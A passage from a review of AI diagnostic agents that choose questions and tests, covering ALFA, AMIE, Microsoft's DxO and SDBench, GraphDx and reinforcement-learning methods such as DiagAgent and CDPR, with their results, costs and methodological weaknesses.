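In *Aligning LLMs to Ask Good Questions*, Li, Mun and colleagues (2025) used a method called ALFA to train the model itself, which the methods above leave unchanged. They collected about 17,000 exchanges from a public forum on health and had a large model rewrite the follow-up questions to be better or worse in one of six respects at a time: clarity, focus, whether a patient could answer, medical accuracy, relevance to the diagnosis, and freedom from leading wording. They then trained small Llama models on about 80,000 pairs to prefer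 the better version.

In simulated consultations based on 302 multiple-choice questions, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 72.5% to 88.1%. Training it to imitate the forum's human questions had already brought it to 85.1%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained more from the pairs, rising from 79.0% with imitation to 87.8%. These scores had little room to rise further, because the component that chose the final answer was right only 86.8% of the time even with complete information.

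Questions that were rated better did not always lead to better diagnoses. With one version of the training, a judge model preferred the trained model's questions to the untrained model's 98% of the time, but diagnostic accuracy was 84.4%. With another version, the judge preferred the trained model's questions only 65% of the time, but accuracy was 86.8%. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated patients, which had only the information that people on the forum had thought to ask for, so better questions often went unanswered.

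When the researchers trained the smaller model without teaching it to avoid leading questions, its accuracy fell by six points, a larger drop than from leaving out any other quality. A question like "The pain doesn't spread to your arm, does it?" invites a no, and a worried or deferential patient may say no even if it does. The simulated patient answered from a written record, so the wording was unlikely to sway it. The six-point drop probably reflects a change in which questions the model asked, and the effect on real patients' answers would add to it.

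### Answers from real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read a scenario, imagined themselves as the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decided what care to seek. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was less often than the control group.

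Missing information explains only part of this drop. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in the rest the participant had no useful advice to follow. Participants also left correct suggestions out of their final answers, which better questioning would not fix.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, although participants had the symptoms in writing. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. One participant seems to have held back details to check the model's suggestions against them. The study is good evidence of what people leave out when nobody asks. It is a poor guide to how an agent designed to take a history would perform, because it tested 2024 chatbots and users decided what to tell them.

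Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on individual scenarios were unrelated to theirs. The simulated users' decisions about what care to seek were also unnaturally uniform, either always right or always wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. This weakens the case for expecting results from MediQ, MedClarify and ALFA to hold in clinics, since all three used simulated patients. Such patients can show whether a question would help if someone answered it well, but they need careful design. In MediQ, the record supported only 56% of a simply prompted patient's statements, and a more restrictive design raised this to 89%.

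The most relevant evidence from actual patients concerns AMIE, a conversational system from Google. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. AMIE, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept a running summary of the patient, a differential diagnosis and a list of information gaps, and used these to write each question. Before giving its assessment, it summarised the information it had gathered and invited the patient to correct it.

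A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later, the diagnosis in the patient's chart matched one on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases, and one of its top three in 75%. Evaluators who did not know which lists were AMIE's found no significant difference in quality between them and those of the clinicians who saw the patients.

This result is far more encouraging than the British study's, but the two studies differ in many ways. AMIE's patients described their own symptoms and did not have to work out a diagnosis themselves, and a newer model led the interview. The clinic also made the task easier by accepting only patients with a single complaint and excluding pregnant patients, people with mental health problems and anyone without a computer. Clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis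 they recorded. The study shows that real patients can give such a system the information it needs, but without a comparison group it can't show whether AMIE's way of choosing questions beats a standard questionnaire.

Better question selection can recover a fact that the patient would have given if asked, but it does little to fix a wrong or vague answer. If a symptom is as informative as the blood test in the earlier infection example, an accurate yes raises the probability from 20% to 69%. If one answer in five is wrong, a yes raises it only to 42%, and an agent that assumes the answer is accurate will be badly overconfident. Reading a summary back to the patient, as AMIE does, can catch a misunderstanding, but not something the patient misremembers or prefers to hide. A vague answer needs a second, plainer question. MedClarify's software instead leaves replies such as "I am not sure"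 out of the case notes, which keeps them tidy but removes the record that the question was asked and remains unresolved.

### The patient's time and danger signs

BED-LLM caps the number of questions at 20 and MedClarify at 10, but neither penalizes extra questions within its limit. Patients may find those extra questions burdensome. Ten technically trained people who tried Marozzo and Liò's system rated its time efficiency at 3.0 out of 5, against 4.8 for a model that answered directly, although they preferred the longer process overall. AMIE's patients reported high satisfaction, but they were volunteers who received at least $25. Long interviews can also reduce accuracy. When Li, Balachandran and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, accuracy eventually fell as that number rose.

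Subtracting a small penalty from each question's expected information gain would end an interview sooner, but it would also cut some important questions. Suppose a patient with a sudden headache has a 1% chance of bleeding around the brain, and that 90% of patients with a bleed say the pain peaked within seconds, as do 10% of those without one. Asking about this has an expected information gain of only 0.02 bits, whereas a question that separates two equally likely harmless causes could have a gain of 0.53 bits. Yet a yes would raise the chance of a bleed to 8%, which is much too high to send someone home without a scan.

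MedClarify's formula could make this worse, because it gives yes and no answers equal weight however unlikely one of them is. With the same figures, the entropy part of its score would be about −0.13 bits, lower than a question with no bearing on the diagnosis would get. The other parts of the score might not make up the difference.

One remedy is to give severe diseases extra weight, as CaRDI does. More simply, the software can ask about a fixed list of danger signs for each complaint before it scores anything else. In the British study, two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Little evidence shows how well question-choosing agents handle such cases. Wong and colleagues did not assess the safety of MedClarify's questions, and the AMIE study enrolled only patients whom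 clinic staff had already judged not to need emergency care.

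## Choosing tests with assigned roles and a budget: DxO and SDBench

The systems in the previous section chose only questions. SDBench, the Microsoft simulation whose short baseline prompt appeared earlier, also lets an agent order tests, and it adds up the cost of each case. Its developers also built an agent to run in it, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO, or DxO). In DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, one of whom argues for spending less.

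Nori and colleagues posted a preprint in June 2025, and *Science* published the final paper on 22 October 2026. The final paper added a second set of cases and tested doctors with access to reference material, so its figures should be kept separate from the preprint's.

### How SDBench runs a case

The main set has 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks them because they are difficult and make good teaching material. Some of the diagnoses are common, such as pneumonia from Covid-19, and others are very rare, such as low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a tumour. A case runs like this:

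1. The agent receives a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antibiotics had not helped.
2. The agent asks questions or orders tests. It must name each test, so a request for "blood work" is too vague.
3. The Gatekeeper, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, returns the finding. Under rules that physicians devised, it gives no interpretation or hints, and reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis only if the agent requests the exact test.
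4. Once the agent commits to a diagnosis, a third component, the Judge, scores it, and a cost estimator totals the bill.

Agents and doctors often ask for information that the journal's case report doesn't include. In early trials the Gatekeeper answered these requests with "Not Available", which let the agent infer that it had departed from what the patient's real doctors did. The researchers therefore had the Gatekeeper make up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

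In one published transcript, the Gatekeeper made up much of the information it gave DxO. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue in her chest and abdomen. DxO asked 15 questions before ordering its first test, and the Gatekeeper made up nine of the answers. DxO's first suspected diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition that can scar many organs. DxO ordered the blood test for it, and the Gatekeeper made up a normal result. DxO then moved Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare build-up of certain immune cells, to the top of its list of diagnoses and ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. The Gatekeeper made up both results, and both matched what the panel had predicted for Erdheim–Chester disease.

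The Gatekeeper has access to the correct diagnosis when it makes up a test result, which is a weakness in SDBench's design. Real tests give false positives and false negatives, and a result written to fit the case is less likely to be wrong. An agent may therefore get more information from an unusual test in SDBench than from the same test on a real patient. The doctors in the study used the same Gatekeeper and had the same advantage, but it probably favors whoever orders the most tests.

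A panel of physicians reviewed 508 Gatekeeper responses, some real and some invented, for clues, unrequested findings and interpretation. They flagged eight, but after discussion agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. This is good evidence against leaks in the wording, but it doesn't settle whether the invented results are too reliable.

### Scores and prices

The Judge uses OpenAI's o3 and a five-point scale written by physicians. It compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one on the disease, its cause, its site in the body, specificity and completeness. A 5 means the diagnosis is the same or more precise, and a 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off. A 3 means the general category is right but a major error would change the work-up or outlook. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, on the grounds that the patient's care would be largely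 the same.

To test the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of DxO and 56 from doctors. Agreement between the physicians and the Judge was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Nearly all of DxO's answers were correct, so chance agreement was high and even a few disagreements lowered kappa a lot. The physicians and the Judge disagreed on only five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the Judge was too strict. The same model, o3, was both the Judge and the model behind DxO's main results, but it doesn't seem to have been lenient with its own answers.

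Questions and physical examination together count as a visit, which costs $300 and lasts until the agent orders a test. To price a test, a language model converts the order into American billing codes, and the software looks up the codes in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of requests, and a language model estimated the remaining prices.

Under these rules, twenty questions in a row cost the same as one. The transcript also shows something close to a loophole. In its third round of questions, DxO asked whether the woman had had any recent scans, and the Gatekeeper returned detailed CT and MRI findings, including thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. Under the pricing rule, those scans would add nothing to DxO's bill. That is partly defensible, because a hospital's agent could have found the report in her record, although no patient would recite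 it. But it would make any agent that asks about past tests look cheaper than one that orders them. A single transcript can't show how often this happened.

### A panel played by one model

DxO's prompt gives the language model five parts to play:

- **Dr Hypothesis** ranks the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate those conditions.
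- **Dr Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- **Dr Stewardship** argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- **Dr Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates and then agrees to either ask up to five questions, order up to three tests, or give a diagnosis if its certainty is above a threshold. One model writes all five parts, so the panel provides much less than five independent opinions, and none of the roles will suggest a disease the model has never learned about. But the roles do make the model write out considerations it might otherwise skip.

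The panel's reasoning is an informal version of the value-of-information calculation described earlier. The panel is prompted to give probabilities, but in the published transcript it only ranks its three leading diseases and names a "decisive test". At one point, Dr Stewardship notes that the chosen tests are all cheap and that none repeats another.

With the optional budget tracker, a separate call to a language model estimates the price of each test and the total so far before the panel places an order, and the panel can then cancel tests. Nori and colleagues ran DxO in five versions. The first answered from the opening summary alone, and the second could only ask questions. The third used the budget tracker with a spending limit, and the fourth could order tests with no spending limit. The fifth, called the ensemble, ran several panels separately with no spending limit and had another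 panel choose among their diagnoses.

The preprint's best illustration is a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. With the baseline prompt, o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered expensive tests including a brain MRI and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. DxO's panel considered in its first round that the patient might have swallowed a toxin in hospital, and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test for toxic alcohols supported this, and the total cost was $795. This result depended on the patient answering honestly. The researchers found the case while looking for ones where the two systems disagreed, so it shows how DxO can help but is little evidence of how often it does.

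### Results in the 2025 preprint

Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing DxO. Twenty-one doctors worked on those 56 cases, while the AI systems worked on all 304.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without reference material | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, baseline prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, baseline prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
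| DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budgeted DxO was slightly more accurate than o3 with the baseline prompt and cost less than a third as much, so a hospital could easily choose between those two. Choosing between the budgeted DxO and the DxO ensemble is harder. For every 1,000 such patients, the ensemble would correctly diagnose 56 more but cost about $4.8 million more, or about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth the money may depend on whether the disease can be treated, which SDBench doesn't take into account.

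The cost per extra correct diagnosis doesn't rise steadily either. It is about $117,000 when moving from the budgeted version to the unlimited one, and about $68,000 when moving from the unlimited version to the ensemble. These figures are based on about six and eleven cases, respectively, so the order could easily reverse in another sample. The ensemble is also better suited to a simulation than to a clinic, because a real patient would have to undergo every test that any of its panels ordered. Its reported cost includes all of these tests, with duplicates removed.

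With a strong model, DxO mostly saved money. The unlimited version's gain of 3.3 percentage points over o3 with the baseline prompt was not statistically significant, but the drop in cost was. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues suggest that the roles keep weaker models from overlooking rare diseases or settling too early, and make stronger ones more disciplined about testing. That seems plausible, but the preprint reports no runs with individual roles removed, so we can't separate the contributions of Dr Challenger and Dr Stewardship from the effect of having the model reason for longer.

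The baseline results also give a reason not to judge an agent by its spending alone. More accurate models tended to spend more. The researchers think the weaker models spent less because they considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have found the right one.

A small side experiment compared DxO ordering tests together with ordering them one at a time. On the 56 hidden cases, it was right 83.9% of the time either way, but ordering one at a time cost $3,991 per case instead of $5,084, probably because an early result can make a later test unnecessary. The main results still used batches because clinicians advised that ordering tests together is more realistic. Batching spares the patient discomfort and waiting, which SDBench doesn't include in its cost estimates.

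### The *Science* paper

In the published paper, DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors allowed to use textbooks and online references scored 36%, and doctors without them scored 22%. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

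Reference material therefore raised the doctors' score by 14 points. The preprint's ban on it was reasonable because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors use such material every day, and the ban partly accounts for the preprint's claim that DxO was four times as accurate as the doctors. In the *Science* paper, DxO was still a little over twice as accurate as the doctors with references.

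The emergency cases come from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified hospital records, and are closer to ordinary hospital work than the journal cases. The doctors did better on them and DxO did slightly worse, which narrowed DxO's lead from 47 points to 33. DxO's advantage evidently doesn't depend on knowing about diseases that most doctors never see, though that knowledge may explain part of its larger lead on the journal cases.

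*Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that work-ups cost less when DxO designs them than when doctors do. In the preprint, the $2,396 version cost less than the doctors' $2,963, but the two more accurate versions cost more. For the *Science* paper, EconoTimes describes a cost-optimised version that scored 81% on the journal cases at an estimated cost less than half that of comparison systems. The reported saving probably applies to that version, not to the one that scored 83%. All of these costs are based on list prices for simulated orders and don't show that any hospital has saved money.

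Outside researchers can now run their own comparisons. *SDBench*, the simulation's project page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, provides the code and a baseline agent that runs on GPT-5 by default. The journal cases require a licence from the publisher, and the MIMIC cases require training and a data agreement. Five invented cases are open to anyone, but only for development and testing. Independent runs would be particularly useful for checking how far the results depend on the Gatekeeper's invented findings.

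### How much the comparison with doctors shows

According to the preprint, the doctors practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. On average, they spent 11.8 minutes on each case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests. The most accurate doctor diagnosed 41% of cases correctly.

Differences in the cases can't explain the gap, because the AI systems did somewhat better on the doctors' 56 cases than on the full set. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, since the journal published most of those 56 after the models' training data ended. The doctors' working conditions are a more serious concern. They typed every request into a chat window, and the researchers asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to rush. Twelve minutes is very little time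 for a case that would normally involve several departments. A primary care doctor who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, but the doctors in SDBench had no one to refer to. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer comparison. Neither version of the study tested this, so the results show how DxO compares with individual generalists, but not whether it would do better than hospitals normally do with such patients.

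The simulation also makes the start of a case easier than it is in practice. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But SDBench's cases begin with a short summary that can include the results of earlier tests. The summary for the 63-year-old woman included the thickened tissue. Another, about a man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs, included an abnormal chest scan and the proportion of red cells in his blood.

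None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives, which makes the accuracy figures weaker evidence of how well an agent chooses tests. Suppose a test for a rare disease has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If one patient in five has the disease, as may be true by the time a case has baffled several doctors, 82% of positive results are correct. If one in 1,000 has it, fewer than 2% are. An agent tuned on the journal cases could learn to pursue rare diseases and keep doing so in a clinic where this is almost never worthwhile. The emergency cases reduce this problem, but they still come from people ill enough to go to hospital.

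The last difficulty is that SDBench uses price to represent everything bad about a test. Price discourages an agent from ordering everything and often rises with invasiveness, but it can be a very poor guide to risk. An MRI may cost more than a biopsy and be much safer. In the published transcript, Dr Stewardship approved a needle biopsy of tissue near the kidney or the aorta, and the bill would be the same whether or not the patient bled. The preprint lists other burdens that its prices leave out, including discomfort, delay during an acute illness and travel. Minimising SDBench's bill therefore reduces harm only incidentally.

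Microsoft next plans to study DxO in a hospital, working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date. Patients will interact with DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent evaluations. The Express Tribune reports that the study will test how well DxO can triage people in emergency waiting rooms. Many people in waiting rooms have minor complaints, so the study should provide the first real evidence of how often DxO raises false alarms. It may reveal little about test selection, because triage happens before most tests, and comparing DxO's assessments with doctors' would not show whether the tests DxO chose would have helped anyone.

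### Guiding the choice with a knowledge graph

In DxO, the language model weighs diseases, tests and prices in text. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model write down medical knowledge in advance, in a form that ordinary software can calculate with. It uses a knowledge graph, which is a network of diseases, their features and the tests that can detect those features.

The language model DeepSeek-V3 builds the graph without human help. For each disease on a list, it names the important symptoms, signs and risk factors, and labels each as almost always present, common, often absent or almost never present. Tan and colleagues chose four broad labels because language models are poor at giving exact probabilities. The model also names the tests that could confirm each feature and rates their cost and invasiveness. A further step merges duplicate terms. If a term entered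 as a symptom is also a disease, such as heart failure in a patient with kidney disease, the software keeps both roles.

During a consultation, a language model extracts findings from the patient's answers and test results and matches them to the graph. Software then scores each disease, adding points for features that are present and subtracting them for expected features that are absent. Suppose the four labels are worth 2, 1, −1 and −2 points, and an absent feature counts half as much in the opposite direction. For a patient with a fever and no rash, flu gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points if fever is common in flu and rash is often absent. If fever and rash are both almost always present in measles, measles gets 2 − 1 = 1 point, so flu ranks higher.

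The software next gives each unknown feature a value, based on how strongly it is linked to the leading diseases and how much it differs between them. It ranks the tests with this formula:

Test score = Σ (value of feature × effectiveness of test) / (1 + cost × invasiveness)

The sum covers every feature that the test can check. For example, a blood test and a biopsy might both have an effectiveness of 1. If the blood test checks a feature worth 6 points and its cost and invasiveness are both rated 1, it scores 6 / 2 = 3. If the biopsy checks a feature worth 12 points and both ratings are 3, it scores 12 / 10 = 1.2. The blood test ranks higher, although the biopsy would reveal more. Finally, a language model receives the rankings as advice and decides whether to ask, test or diagnose.

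This discourages invasive tests more directly than SDBench's bill does, and anyone can trace why one test ranked above another. The formulas are rough, though. The disease score doesn't include how common a disease is, so a rare disease and a common one with the same features would get the same score. A symptom shared by all the leading diseases can also score well, because part of a feature's value comes from its link to those diseases, even though asking about it would not help tell them apart.

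Tan and colleagues compared GraphDx with a plain prompt and with DxO on 200 cases based on medical exam questions and 200 based on MIMIC records. A diagnosis counted as a success if a language-model judge scored it at least 8 out of 10. The table shows success rates and average test costs.

| Cases and model | Plain prompt | DxO | GraphDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8%, $1,063 | 75.0%, $2,460 | 88.7%, $537 |
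| Exam, Kimi-k2 | 66.8%, $1,457 | 64.0%, $2,221 | 93.2%, $1,156 |
| Exam, Llama-3.3 | 65.7%, $1,857 | 50.3%, $3,029 | 88.3%, $1,066 |
| MIMIC, DeepSeek-V3 | 56.8%, $737 | 45.0%, $1,497 | 83.0%, $341 |
| MIMIC, Kimi-k2 | 54.2%, $1,041 | 45.0%, $957 | 79.3%, $658 |
| MIMIC, Llama-3.3 | 50.3%, $1,164 | 30.8%, $1,820 | 82.2%, $712 |

DxO did worse than the plain prompt in five of the six comparisons and usually cost more, almost the reverse of Microsoft's findings. With Llama-3.3, it took about 17 turns per case, against about four for the plain prompt. Tan and colleagues think that DxO's elaborate roles need a model that follows complicated instructions well, and that untidy hospital notes confused the debate. But Microsoft's preprint reported gains for DxO with models from six families, including DeepSeek and Llama, so weak models may be only part of the explanation. Microsoft developed DxO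 mainly with GPT-4.1 and on journal cases, and its prompts may not suit other models or simpler cases. A rival team also has less reason to tune DxO than its own system. Assigning roles doesn't reliably improve an agent, so a hospital would have to test DxO with its own model and patients.

Tan and colleagues tested the parts of GraphDx separately, using Llama-3.3 on the exam cases. The model's success rate rose from 65.7% with the plain prompt to 71.5% when it made up a summary of a graph as it went along. Using the real graph without the scoring formulas raised the rate to 77.5%, and adding the formulas raised it to 88.3%. The calculation helped about as much as the stored knowledge. Calculating information gain similarly helped GPT-4o at 20 Questions.

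The graph's list of diseases can narrow the search before a case begins, which is a reason for caution. To check this, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 on MIMIC cases whose correct disease was missing from the graph. GraphDx averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 6.66 for the plain prompt, and test costs fell from $743 to $575. Its lead was about one point, down from 1.7 points on the main set of MIMIC cases. So the graph helps even with diseases it doesn't contain, probably because knowing which tests go with chest pain is useful whatever the cause, but some of the gain on the main set seems to depend on the graph including the correct disease.

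The cost figures are also less reliable than they look. Medical experts' estimates of 143 test costs differed from the software's by an average of $226, which is large compared with an average bill of $341. These errors may partly cancel out when comparing systems. GraphDx's results also come from simulated patients and from models well behind the best current ones, with no doctors for comparison. Nobody has yet published results for GraphDx on SDBench's journal cases, which would be the hardest test of using a list of diseases prepared in advance.

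## Training models to choose tests

DxO and GraphDx change the instructions and software around the language model, whereas training changes the model itself. ALFA trained a model on single questions, using pairs of better and worse wordings. The systems in this section learn from whole encounters. The goal is a testing policy, which is a rule that gives the next action for any set of findings.

### How a model learns from an encounter

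Reinforcement learning treats an encounter as a series of steps:

1. The state is everything the agent knows so far, which is the opening description of the patient plus the tests it has ordered and their results.
2. The model chooses an action, either a test or a final diagnosis.
3. A simulator returns the result, and the software adds it to the state.
4. Once the model gives a diagnosis, the software scores the encounter. The score is the reward.
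5. An update makes the actions in high-scoring encounters more likely and those in low-scoring encounters less likely.

A common version, called GRPO, runs the model several times on the same case and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of four attempts reach the right diagnosis, the update makes everything the model did in those two more likely. If all four are right and the reward depends only on correctness, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the case, even if one attempt used two tests and another used ten.

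A simpler method is imitation, in which the model learns to predict the next action in recorded work-ups. This needs no simulator, but the training doesn't show what the model's own choices would have led to.

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, compared the two methods. A past patient's record contains results only for the tests that someone ordered, so they first built DiagGym, a 7-billion-parameter language model that writes a result for any test. They trained it on 114,239 hospital records from MIMIC. For each request, DiagGym receives the patient's history, the earlier results and the final diagnosis. Three physicians reviewed 100 of its simulated cases, and at least two of them found the results coherent in 95, compared with 54 for DeepSeek-V3 when prompted to do the same job.

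DiagAgent was trained in DiagGym. On 750 held-out MIMIC cases, the untrained 14-billion-parameter model diagnosed 34.9% correctly. Training it to imitate about 15,000 recorded work-ups raised this to 47.6%, and training the original model with reinforcement learning instead, after brief imitation training on 1,000 cases, raised it to 62.7%. Encounters averaged 6.7 turns with reinforcement learning, compared with 7.6 with imitation. Training the imitation model for longer didn't help. However, DiagGym also supplied the test results in this comparison, which favours the agent trained there.

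### Putting a price on a correct diagnosis

A reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to avoid a test that might help slightly. The basic remedy is to subtract the cost:

Reward = correctness − weight × cost

The reward is 1 for a right diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one, minus the dollar cost of tests multiplied by a weight. Suppose further tests would add 3 percentage points of accuracy for $1,000. They would raise the expected reward by 0.03 and lower it by 1,000 times the weight, so the two effects cancel at a weight of 0.00003 per dollar. At that weight, the reward values one correct diagnosis at about $33,300 (1 divided by 0.00003). The model should continue testing if the weight is lower than this and stop if it is higher.

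In the table, which extends the example, an agent makes the right diagnosis 60% of the time from the patient's history alone. The first $1,000 of tests raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points, the second by 3 and the third by half a point.

| Value of a correct diagnosis | Gain needed to justify $1,000 | Spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20 points | $0 | 60% |
| $20,000 | 5 points | $1,000 | 70% |
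| $100,000 | 1 point | $2,000 | 73% |
| $500,000 | 0.2 points | $3,000 | 73.5% |

With the heaviest weight on cost, the agent learns to guess from the history, even though spending $1,000 on tests would have brought one more correct diagnosis for every ten patients. With the lightest, it learns to spend $200,000 for each extra correct diagnosis in the last round. Unlike a value-of-information calculation, this reward doesn't account for which disease the patient has, so the agent is penalized no more for missing a cancer than for missing a cold.

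*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) bases its reward on where the right diagnosis ranks in the agent's list, so second place earns half as much as first, and measures each test's cost as a fraction of the most expensive test's. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) discourages guessing by penalizing any diagnosis given without a work-up, but gives no extra reward for gathering evidence. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) limits average spending instead of fixing the weight on cost. The weight starts at zero and adjusts during training to keep spending below the limit. A clinic may find it easier to choose a budget than to put a price on a correct diagnosis, although the budget still implies one.

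### Crediting one test among many

Subtracting the total cost gives a wasteful encounter a lower score than an efficient one, but it doesn't identify which tests were wasteful. If an agent orders six tests and gets the diagnosis right, the second may have been enough to establish the diagnosis, making the last four unnecessary. Working out which steps contributed to the result is known as the credit-assignment problem. Asking doctors to grade every step would be slow and expensive, and they would often disagree because many different work-ups can lead to the same diagnosis.

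Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CDPR*, compare the model's choices with other actions it might have taken. At each step, their method samples eight possible next actions and, if they vary enough, takes up to four of the most common as candidates. From each candidate, it runs four short continuations of at most three steps, ending in a diagnosis. Each continuation scores 1 point for a correct diagnosis, minus penalties for the number of tests, their price and any request for a test that isn't in the record. The chosen action's credit is its average score minus the average for all the candidates. To save computing time, the method reuses continuations from other attempts at the same case where it can.

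For an invented example, take a patient with pain in the upper abdomen and count only the paper's penalty of 0.05 per test.

| Next action | Correct diagnoses | Average number of tests | Score | Credit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for pancreatitis | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| Repeat white-cell count | 2 of 4 | 3 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Diagnose now | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The repeat count gets a negative credit even if the attempt later ends in the right diagnosis. But before the update, CDPR's software adds up the credits in each attempt, halves the sum and combines it with the final reward into a single score. The update then uses that score to reinforce or discourage every action in the attempt equally, so it doesn't single out the repeat count. Attempts with poor choices score lower, so the model should still learn to avoid those choices over many cases.

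Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, on 23,377 MIMIC cases and tested it on 750 others. The simulator returned recorded results.

| Model | Correct | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 32.4% | 1.38 | $39.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for correctness only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |
| Qwen3-4B with CDPR | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| DiagAgent-14B | 41.3% | 6.16 | $191.81 |
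| GPT-5.4, untrained for this task | 42.9% | 2.20 | $62.80 |

This is a good result for such a small model. But the comparison with correctness-only training makes the counterfactual method look better than it should, because the correctness-only version had no cost penalties. A fairer baseline would have subtracted the same penalties from its final reward. Without one, we can't tell how much of the saving comes from better credit assignment and how much from including prices.

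Even lightly weighted penalties reduced testing and its cost. Removing only the price penalty raised the average cost from $36.65 to $79.20, and removing only the penalty per test raised the number of tests from 2.1 to 4.1. Accuracy fell by about one point in both cases despite the extra testing.

A heavy weight on price is harder to spot, but CDPR may have one. Its price penalty is 0.02, and if that applies to each dollar, a correct diagnosis is worth only $50 in the comparisons between actions (correctness also counts separately in the final reward). On 952 cases from a hospital that had supplied no training data, CDPR was right 30.1% of the time at $16.58 per case, and DiagAgent-14B was right 34.2% of the time at $263.17. Peng and colleagues consider CDPR's trade-off more relevant to real clinics, but DiagAgent's extra spending comes to about $5,900 per additional correct diagnosis, which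 would be worthwhile for anyone who values one at $33,300. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than either, at 37.0%, and cost $67.39 per case with about as many tests as CDPR.

Three physicians also rated 300 individual decisions without knowing which system had made them. On a five-point scale, CDPR scored 4.7 for diagnostic gain and 4.5 for cost-effectiveness, while the best of the four other systems scored 4.0 on each. These ratings are useful support because they don't depend on the automated scoring, but the physicians didn't rate the correctness-only model.

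### Learning from filtered attempts

Imitation can work much better if the examples include obstacles. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. They first had a language model rewrite each report as an ideal work-up in which every test was available and informative. A model trained on these work-ups did no better than the original model prompted to reason in the same format. The trained model had learned the format but got stuck whenever a test was unavailable or a result didn't fit.

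They then had two stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini and Baichuan-M3, work through the simulated patients without seeing the answers. Several attempts started from the same point, and others branched off partway through. They filtered the attempts in two ways, both based on knowledge graphs. One filter cut off the end of an attempt if the leading diagnosis was further from the correct disease than the first guess had been, which kept the useful beginning of an attempt that ended badly. The other removed turns whose tests had little connection to the diagnoses that the model added or dropped next.

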